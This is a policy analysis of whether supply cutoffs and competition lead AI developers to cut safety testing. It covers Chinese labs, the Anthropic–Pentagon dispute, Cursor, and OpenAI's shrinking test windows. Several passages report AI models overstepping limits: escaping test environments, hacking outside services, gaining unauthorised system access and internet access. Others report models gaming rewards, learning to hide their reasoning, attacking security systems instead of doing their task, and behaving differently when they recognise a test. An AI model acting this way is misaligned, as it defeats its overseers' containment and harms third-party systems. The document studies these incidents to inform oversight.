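Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that Chinese developers had stayed close behind American ones despite the controls (Chan 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). Chan thinks they probably did this through a combination of more efficient models, smuggled chips, rented foreign compute and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

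Chinese developers publish their efficiency work, so it is well documented. Many of their models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only part of the model is active at any moment. DeepSeek found a way to process long texts with less computation, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot, the maker of the Kimi models, stores the numbers in one of its models at low precision so that the model needs less computing power to run.

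Chinese companies also turned to domestic chips. These made up 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Chan, whereas Nvidia had held at least 90 percent before 2023. Huawei, which made about half of the domestic chips sold, was expected to produce 750,000 units of its latest AI chip in 2026.

The evidence on smuggling is less direct. US officials and news reports have claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot used Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell in China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwells. If this is right, some developers lost less of their chip supply than the rules imply.

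A large gap in training compute remained. Luong compares the largest American and Chinese training runs of 2025 for which figures are public. Training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times as many as the 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max.

A developer can adopt any of these responses without testing its finished models less. Distillation could still make models more dangerous, because a developer might copy a stronger model's abilities without its safeguards.

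### Slower, but not visibly hurried

Delay is the controls' best-documented effect on schedules. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Chan also concludes that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up China's chip industry in the long run.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has tried to measure how far Chinese developers are behind US developers. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had seen, on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics (CAISI 2026). Two were not public, so DeepSeek could not have trained the model on them.

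CAISI combined the results into a single score for each model, on a scale where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek's V4 scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The odds of success were about three times as high for Opus 4.6 as for V4, and about 12 times as high for GPT-5.5 as for V4. CAISI put V4 about eight months behind the best American models and roughly level with GPT-5. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked about as good as models that were two months old.

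A developer that is behind can still rush. The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han gave weak evidence that people take more risks when they fall behind. But nobody seems to have published the planned and actual dates of training runs and releases, which would show whether any of the four companies rushed.

### What the developers publish about safety

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* assesses nine developers using 37 indicators of safety practice. Seven outside experts graded evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. A developer's overall score is its average grade across six areas, with an A worth 4 and an F worth 0. The table gives the overall scores and the grades in three of the areas.

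| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D− | C− |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D− | C− |
| xAI | 0.65 | D− | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

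Risk assessment is the area closest to the fourth step of the claim because it includes tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The institute found no mention of such tests for DeepSeek's V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Z.ai gave no details of any biological or chemical tests of GLM-5. It did report that the model scored 43.2 percent on CyberGym, a public test of whether a model can find flaws in real software, but presented the score as a measure of ability, not as part of a risk assessment.

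The leading American developers publish much more about their safety testing. Before releasing Opus 4.7, Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts test how the model could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on 15 simulated computer networks to see whether it could carry out a complete attack.

The three Chinese companies also have not published safety frameworks, documents in which a developer says which risks it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Alibaba does have safety teams for its models and its wider business, and the institute says it is more open than its peers about signs of misalignment in its models.

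Moonshot is not in the index, so its record is harder to compare with the others.

An independent check on DeepSeek's safeguards also gave poor results. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in security as well as performance. CAISI's later report on V4 covers only ability and cost, so it doesn't show whether the safeguards had improved.

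The index relies mainly on public documents, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor practice from poor disclosure. Z.ai, the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, said it had no official safety framework yet. It also said that within the past year it had run an emergency drill and tested whether it could return all users to an earlier model within 12 hours. Readers could not have learned any of this from the company's model reports.

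### What Chinese law asks for

Chinese developers also do safety work that may not be required of Western ones. National rules require them to file their algorithms with regulators, assess a model's security before release, label AI-generated content and train models to refuse certain requests. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of turnover, and regulators can suspend a service.

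According to the Future of Life Institute, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the most extreme risks, such as AI-assisted weapons or a loss of human control. A government framework recommends regular testing for some of these risks. A draft Shanghai standard lists several dangerous abilities, including help with biological weapons, but its detailed testing requirements cover only cyberattacks.

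This matches the grades quite well. Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C− for current harms, which includes tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests, while Meta received a D− and xAI an F. Both Chinese companies received an F in risk assessment, where Chinese law requires little. A developer that was simply short of time would probably have done less of both kinds of work, unless fear of regulators led it to keep doing the required work.

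### Testing did not follow the controls

Researchers cannot look for an effect by comparing DeepSeek's or Moonshot's testing before and after the controls began, because both companies started later, in 2023.

The next best test is whether safety practice worsened when controls tightened and improved when they loosened. The US opened the way for H200 sales to China between the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and the summer 2026 edition. Over that period, DeepSeek's overall grade fell from D to F and Z.ai's from D to D−, while Alibaba's stayed at D−. xAI, which could buy chips freely throughout, also fell from D to F. If a threatened cutoff were the main cause of weak testing, the Chinese developers' grades might have improved.

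This comparison can't establish much because the institute had added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and a new expert had joined its panel. China's import limits also meant that developers got far fewer H200s than the American rule would have allowed.

Z.ai offers another rough comparison. It is on the Entity List, so it faced restrictions beyond the chip rules that applied to every Chinese company, yet it scored highest of the three, though only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba. If losing access to American technology made developers careless, Z.ai might be expected to score lowest. However, answering the survey may have raised its score, and three companies are too few to rule out chance.

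### Less money

Chinese developers have less to spend than their American rivals. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, according to Chan, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are far smaller than either.

Basic tests for dangerous abilities are cheap. CAISI's cybersecurity benchmark has 285 tasks and allows a model about a million tokens (words or parts of words) for each. At DeepSeek's price of $3.48 per million output tokens, running V4 through the benchmark once would cost roughly $1,000. Developers already run many benchmarks of this kind to advertise their models, as Z.ai did with CyberGym.

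Tests that need human experts cost much more, but most of that cost is salaries. A lack of money could therefore explain why a small company doesn't hire biologists to test its model. It doesn't explain why the company publishes no risk assessment at all, and a chip shortage explains that even less.

### Open release

Most Chinese developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers needed to run or modify a model. Once the weights are public, some safety work becomes impossible or pointless, because the developer can't withdraw the model, monitor how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards.

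Testing for dangerous abilities arguably matters more when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't correct a mistake after release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had deliberately trained versions of gpt-oss, whose weights it published, to be good at dangerous biology and cyber tasks, to estimate the worst that misuse could lead to. It had not done this for GPT-5.5, whose weights it keeps private.

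The controls may have encouraged open release. Luong considers it unresolved whether Chinese developers chose open release or adopted it out of necessity. A company without enough chips to serve millions of users can publish its model and let others run it on their own chips. If the chip shortage is part of why Chinese developers release models openly, the controls have weakened safeguards without rushing developers.

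### Later arrival at dangerous abilities

A less capable model has fewer dangerous abilities to test for. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 solved an estimated 32 percent of the cybersecurity tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent. DeepSeek might reasonably have considered V4 less risky.

But OpenAI had already done months of safety work on GPT-4, and V4 is about as capable as GPT-5, a much stronger model than GPT-4. If Chinese developers were following the American pattern eight months late, V4 would have come with the sort of tests that American companies published in 2025. A delay also can't explain why a company wouldn't test whether its model was dangerous.

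### Western developers with plenty of chips

Like DeepSeek, the French company Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, has far less money than the American leaders and has no published safety framework. It also reported no tests of Mistral Large 3 for dangerous abilities. No US rule kept Mistral from buying advanced chips, but it has the lowest score in the index. Its record suggests that a developer can test as little as DeepSeek does without any threat to its chip supply.

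xAI is a different case because it had compute on a scale that no Chinese developer could match. It did publish some results for Grok 4.1, including tests of biological knowledge, cyber skills and deception. One of the index's experts still found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment, and it reported nothing on whether the model could speed up AI research.

In two of the three areas in the table, however, xAI did better than all three Chinese companies. Ample compute may help a little, or xAI may have tested more because its US competitors do. The comparison with Western companies shows that the controls aren't needed to explain a record like DeepSeek's, but they may still have had an effect, since DeepSeek might have tested more without them.

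### What the developers say

Chinese executives have complained about US chip restrictions. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. After the US restricted foreign data centres in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

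When the Future of Life Institute asked Z.ai why it had not published its plan for keeping very advanced AI under control, the company answered that the field was changing fast and many uncertainties remained. It did not blame a lack of compute or time. Its answer was convenient for a company with no plan to show, but blaming a shortage caused by the US government would have been convenient too.

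### The 90 days to February 2027

The November 2026 rule may provide a better test of the claim, because it sets a deadline for some developers. The limit of about 750 chips is far too low for a large training run. With 750 chips running at 40 percent of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second each, repeating the training of Qwen3-Max would take about 19 months. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work, so companies could still rent smaller numbers of chips in separate places. But a developer in the middle of a large run abroad would have to finish by mid-February, move the work or hope that its data centre gets a licence.

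Developers that train on chips in China face no such date, so they are a natural comparison. If developers that rent chips abroad release models sooner after training, and report fewer tests than they did for their previous models, that would be fairly direct evidence for the claim. But most of them reported almost no tests before the rule, so outsiders might not notice if they cut back.

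## Anthropic and Cursor: two US developers threatened with cutoffs in 2026

American developers can also lose suppliers and customers at short notice. In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, three days to change its terms or lose its government business. In August OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX had just bought. Anthropic weakened a safety commitment in the same week as the Pentagon's deadline, but competition explains that change better than the threat does.

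### Three days to drop two restrictions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. In autumn 2025 the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions on military use but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

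On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the demand. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies from working with it. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

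This was a conditional threat, like those in the sabotage debate, but the condition was unrelated to how fast Anthropic worked. Finishing a model sooner would not have helped the company, and three days was hardly enough time to rush one, so even a developer inclined to cut corners had little opportunity to do so.

The dispute shows that threats can also weaken safety directly, because whoever makes the threat can demand fewer safeguards. The four-step chain doesn't include this possibility. If Anthropic had given in, it would have lost two restrictions at once without rushing any of its work.

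### Customers or suppliers?

Hegseth went further in a post on 27 February. According to *The Pentagon Designated Anthropic as a ‘Supply Chain Risk.’* (2026), he barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", effective immediately. Taken literally, this covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which provide Anthropic with computing power and, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) noted, also sell cloud services to the government. The commentary's main concern, however, was the effect on Anthropic's commercial customers.

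Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that Hegseth had no legal power to impose such a ban. The Pentagon's formal letters arrived on 4 March and were much narrower. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026) that the designation applied only when customers used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. He had reason to play down the damage, but the courts also treated the post and the formal designation as separate measures.

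Amazon and Microsoft said they would continue to offer Claude, according to TechRound, and Newsday reported that Microsoft backed Anthropic in court. Selling Claude is different from renting computing power to Anthropic, but a cloud company that planned to drop Anthropic would have been unlikely to make that promise. In its two statements, Anthropic reassured customers but did not mention chips or cloud capacity.

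Hegseth's wording therefore covered Anthropic's suppliers, but there is no sign that the company lost any compute or expected to. The case is weak evidence about supply cutoffs because it mainly involved a threatened loss of customers. Losing customers reduces a developer's revenue, but the developer keeps its chips and can put those that served the lost customers to other uses.

### What the courts left in place

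The Pentagon had sent two letters under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts, as Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* explains. The table shows what happened to each measure.

| Measure | What it restricted | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Federal agencies' use of Anthropic's products | California court blocked it in March and ruled against the government in August |
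| Hegseth's post | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Same |
| First designation (section 3252) | Claude in Pentagon contracts | Same |
| Second designation (section 4713) | Claude in Pentagon contracts | Appeals court upheld it in September; Anthropic wants a rehearing |

In an order issued on 26 March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) restored the situation that existed before 27 February but left the Pentagon free to choose other AI providers. In August, the court found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it.

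The second designation stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend it, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June, according to Miller's *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (2026).

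The appeals court upheld the designation on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) attributes the different result to a law with a broader definition of supply-chain risk. The majority concluded that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The vote was 2–1, according to Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

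These events probably did not shorten Anthropic's planning horizon. Its main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, and it has since announced a funding round of $65 billion. The part of the measures that survived affects only Pentagon contracts. The California court described the measures as threatening to cripple the company, which would be a fair description of the ban in Hegseth's post.

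### The promise to pause

Anthropic's new Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, took effect on 24 February, the day of the meeting with Hegseth. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. A developer that honoured this commitment would have to stop if its safeguards weren't ready, whatever its rivals did.

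Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes the promise depend on those rivals. It applies to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic promises to delay such a model in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
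- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of this kind. Anthropic must then match those competitors' precautions.

Neither promise applies if a less careful rival is close behind. Under the policy, Anthropic also promises a significant effort, but not necessarily a delay, to match a competitor's better safeguard if it could copy it at similar cost.

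Anthropic called this a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said in the policy that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in the announcement: it had found it hard to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, government action on AI safety had been slow, and no company could achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information.

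In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, says the reports and goals should make Anthropic more transparent, though they still rely largely on what the company chooses to say about itself. GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep, but it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

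### Was the Pentagon the reason?

The policy can't have been a response to the three-day deadline, because Hegseth set that deadline on the day the policy took effect. The dispute was already several months old, so the dates don't rule out that it influenced the policy.

The policy's content makes this influence unlikely. It does not cover the two uses that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to permit, and Hegseth had not asked Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. Two days after dropping that promise, Anthropic refused to permit the two uses. If it had been weakening its safeguards to please the Pentagon, it would presumably have started with the disputed ones.

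Anthropic may not have given its real reasons, since it would have been reluctant to admit that a threat had worked. The closest thing to a link with the threat is its complaint about an "anti-regulatory political climate", for which it could partly blame the administration that was threatening it. But that climate would have made pausing alone unattractive even without the dispute. Anthropic had also loosened a safety rule in October 2024, long before the dispute. It extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing.

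The new promise resembles the 2013 race model, in which a developer with a lead can take more safety precautions. It also creates a possible link between supply and safety. If a cutoff caused Anthropic to lose its lead, the promise would no longer require the company to delay a dangerous model, whereas losing the lead would have made no difference under the earlier policy. This effect is hypothetical, and by July Anthropic had revised the policy again, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

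### Testing before and after the threat

The tests of Anthropic's systems mentioned earlier don't suggest that the company suddenly cut back on testing. The rushed outside tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 came before the threat, while METR's longer check of internal monitoring and the expert tests of Opus 4.7 came in the month of the designation or later. But these were different kinds of tests on different systems, so they can't show whether Anthropic tested more or less overall.

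Counting the evaluations published for each model would not settle the matter. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so those tests no longer show that a model is safe. Dropping them would save time and lose little information. The company learns more from slower laboratory studies, but more powerful models are already available by the time one ends.

The quality of the tests matters too. In an assessment of incidents later that year, Anthropic admitted that its checks before release had not shown how badly its models could misbehave. Checks can fail in this way even if nobody shortens them. Anthropic has since added tests for this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can't solve without breaking the rules.

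### Training that Anthropic slowed down

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic described several times when it gave up speed for safety. Most of them involved reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. A model may learn to cheat if a task rewards cheating.

In February the company discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after seeing signs of cheating. In April it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features.

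The August pause followed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic paused the riskier training tasks for several weeks while it built a system to detect and block attempts to escape a test environment. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) includes a similar explanation from the company. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August.

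Anthropic also paused some safety evaluations because the tests had become dangerous. It stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. Someone who only counted tests might have mistaken this for cutting corners.

The same post contains evidence of haste. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than its systems could check them. Staff sometimes dismissed valid warnings, and some training runs accidentally rewarded models for what they wrote in their private reasoning, which could teach them to hide their reasoning. These problems are close to what one would expect if the claim were true, but Anthropic linked them to the growing number of tasks, and similar problems with cheating dated back to an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

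Anthropic wrote this account after embarrassing incidents, when it had good reason to emphasise its caution. If the account is accurate, Anthropic slowed some of its work in April while the Pentagon was still shutting it out of contracts. That counts against the idea that any serious threat makes a developer rush. It is much weaker evidence about supply cutoffs, because the California court had by then blocked the wider ban and Anthropic's compute was not obviously at risk. The August pause also shows that a developer may stop some training after dropping a general promise to do so, at least when the danger is visible and the pause lasts only weeks.

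### Cursor loses a model supplier

Cursor lets programmers choose between AI models from different companies. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in June 2026 to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion and completed the purchase in August, according to Shah and Kalia of Reuters.

On 28 August, OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced the cutoff and proposed 12 November as the date. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The proposed date gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed, but OpenAI would not supply any future models in the meantime.

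Cursor was already developing a substitute before it received the notice. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted SpaceX as saying that it had been training a model with Cursor for several months and would release it soon. The notice therefore can't be why the companies began building the model. They may have wanted protection against this kind of cutoff, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding tools that compete with Cursor.

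The cutoff was also incomplete. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), programmers could keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts. Neither Cursor nor SpaceX would lose chips or power, so they could continue training after 12 November. The date put pressure on them to offer customers a good alternative, which might encourage an early release, but the other models available in Cursor reduced that pressure.

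Connecting the notice with less careful work would require knowing whether SpaceX moved the joint model's release forward after 28 August and which planned tests it dropped. A release with few published tests would not be enough evidence, because xAI already had an F in the summer safety index, and the evidence for that grade predates OpenAI's notice by almost three months.

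## OpenAI's safety testing time, 2023–2026

OpenAI is the best-documented example of an AI developer shortening its safety tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers who once had months with a new model now had days. OpenAI was trying to keep up with rivals and faced no threat from a supplier at the time, so the case shows what can happen to safety work when a developer hurries for reasons other than a cutoff. In 2026, however, OpenAI twice halted some of its most important training because its models had got past the barriers meant to contain them.

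### From six months to days

The report appeared on 11 April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released its o3 model. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and other groups had recently had only days to assess OpenAI's models, with fewer resources. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4. One tester called the reduction "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

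The sources blamed competition, and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* lists Meta, Google and xAI as the rivals OpenAI wanted to keep up with. OpenAI wasn't short of money, since it had announced a $40 billion funding round earlier that month.

The report also described weaker tests. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models (train them further on specialised data) to check whether people could misuse them, for instance to develop biological weapons. This takes custom data and outside experts, and OpenAI had reportedly done it only for older, less capable models. Its safety report on o3-mini gave a fine-tuning result for GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI also had testers work on checkpoints, versions saved before development is complete, so a model could reach the public without anyone having tested its final form.

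OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a fair answer for tests made up of standard questions, which a computer can run and mark overnight, but it doesn't address the complaint about fine-tuning well, because experts still have to prepare the data and judge what the altered model can do. OpenAI later ran fine-tuning tests on gpt-oss but not on GPT-5.5.

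### Comparing like with like

The six months for GPT-4 and the days in the newspaper report are not directly comparable. The six months covered more than testing, and OpenAI presumably had to invent many of the tests during that period. The newspaper was reporting how long particular testers had with a model. It is fairer to compare how long the same tester had with each successive model.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, lists testing periods that developers and outside evaluators have published. An AI model did most of the research and the blogger checked only some of it, so individual figures may be wrong. The table combines this list with OpenAI's own figure for GPT-4 and one for GPT-6 Astra from NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. SecureBio is a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology.

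| Model and launch | Who did the work | Reported time before launch |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI | About six months, including safety research |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside testers | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
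| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | SecureBio | 6 days, of which 4 were business days |

METR had more time with o3 than with either of the two earlier models in the table, which doesn't match the newspaper's account. Other testers may well have had less time, and the newspaper's sources included people inside the company. The steepest drop in testing time in the table came before the newspaper's report, between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o1-preview that September, although the GPT-4o figure covers a whole testing programme and the o1-preview figure covers one organisation.

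SecureBio's figures can't be compared with METR's because METR tests other abilities, such as how well models work on their own. But SecureBio had less time with Astra than with GPT-5.5, a less capable model. According to NPR, SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its assessment because OpenAI had agreed to five business days, and it then got four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says that evaluators often need at least 20 business days.

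Other developers also give outside evaluators little time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that they often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, according to miclchen. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop.

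One reason is that developers now release models more often. R&D World (2026) cites a tracker in which the median gap between a leading developer's main releases was 49 days in the first part of 2026, down from about 170 days in 2023. Twenty business days are four weeks, more than half of the newer gap and about a sixth of the older one.

Shorter tests don't necessarily mean less testing overall. A company that releases a model every 49 days releases seven or eight a year. An evaluator with 10 days for each would spend about 75 days a year testing that company's models, and could reuse much of its earlier work. But it could not finish a six-week laboratory study in any of those 10-day periods.

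### What testers can do with their time

The number of testers and their access to the model matter as well as the time they have. Microsoft used more than 70 experts to test GPT-5 over several weeks, though it is a major investor in OpenAI and not an independent evaluator. For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI provided a version of the model without its usual safeguards. That version found a way to get past certain systems that screen orders for synthetic DNA, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient for a criminal to use. Testers with only the public version might have seen only refusals in the same amount of time.

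OpenAI took much longer to assess some of Astra's dangers than others. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety rules. The company had reached this view after a few days of tests. It did not conclude until 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that Astra had reached that level and could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

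Some of the evidence behind that conclusion would have been hard to collect in a week. Astra scored 100 percent on an existing hacking test, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so the company built another test from 20 more recent flaws. Experts also had Astra attack a well-protected browser and operating system, and it succeeded against both. Testing gave cause for alarm within a few days, but it took more than three weeks to establish how serious the danger was.

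OpenAI also tested whether Astra would attack security systems instead of doing its assigned task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried this in 56 percent of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, cautions that Astra's awareness of being tested limits what such results can prove. More testing time alone wouldn't solve this problem, because a model that recognises a test can behave well for 20 days as easily as for four.

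SecureBio got a day less than agreed, even though OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release by several weeks. The delay may have come before a version was ready for biology tests, but the episode suggests that outside testers can be short of time even when the developer isn't rushing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies have "all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms to evaluators.

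### A clause for careless rivals

OpenAI updated its safety rules, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), four days after the newspaper report. When the publication Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the new document. The update in effect made quick testing OpenAI's official approach. According to the framework, the company was releasing better models more often than ever, so it needed evaluations that suited a faster pace, along with periodic deeper studies to check them.

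The framework also lets OpenAI relax its required safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

The reasoning makes some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from another company's model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model may only send attackers elsewhere. The reasoning makes much less sense for a model that acts against its developer's wishes, because a rival losing control of its model doesn't make OpenAI's less dangerous. The conditions are also weaker than they look, because OpenAI decides for itself whether it has met them, and keeping stronger safeguards than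 a very careless rival would take little effort.

The clause doesn't mention testing time, so it can't explain the short tests, some of which came before it. A threat to OpenAI's chips or power wouldn't trigger it either. It links OpenAI's safeguards to what its rivals do, much as Anthropic's 2026 policy made the company's promise to delay depend on competitors. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced using the clause, and by August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

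### Two pauses and a shelved model

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked five services, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. It also moved resources towards safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

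That pause lasted two weeks, but OpenAI did not restart its largest planned training run until 28 August, after it had put new safety and security requirements in place. Meanwhile, it continued with smaller runs and evaluations. In an August post, OpenAI said that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

On 20 September another model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI then had AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown software flaws and several routes to the internet. The company fixed the problems it found and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier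 AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was allowed to do. OpenAI's list of releases up to 4 November includes two cheaper models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not Astra. If the report is right, the decision is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's tests could still stop a release.

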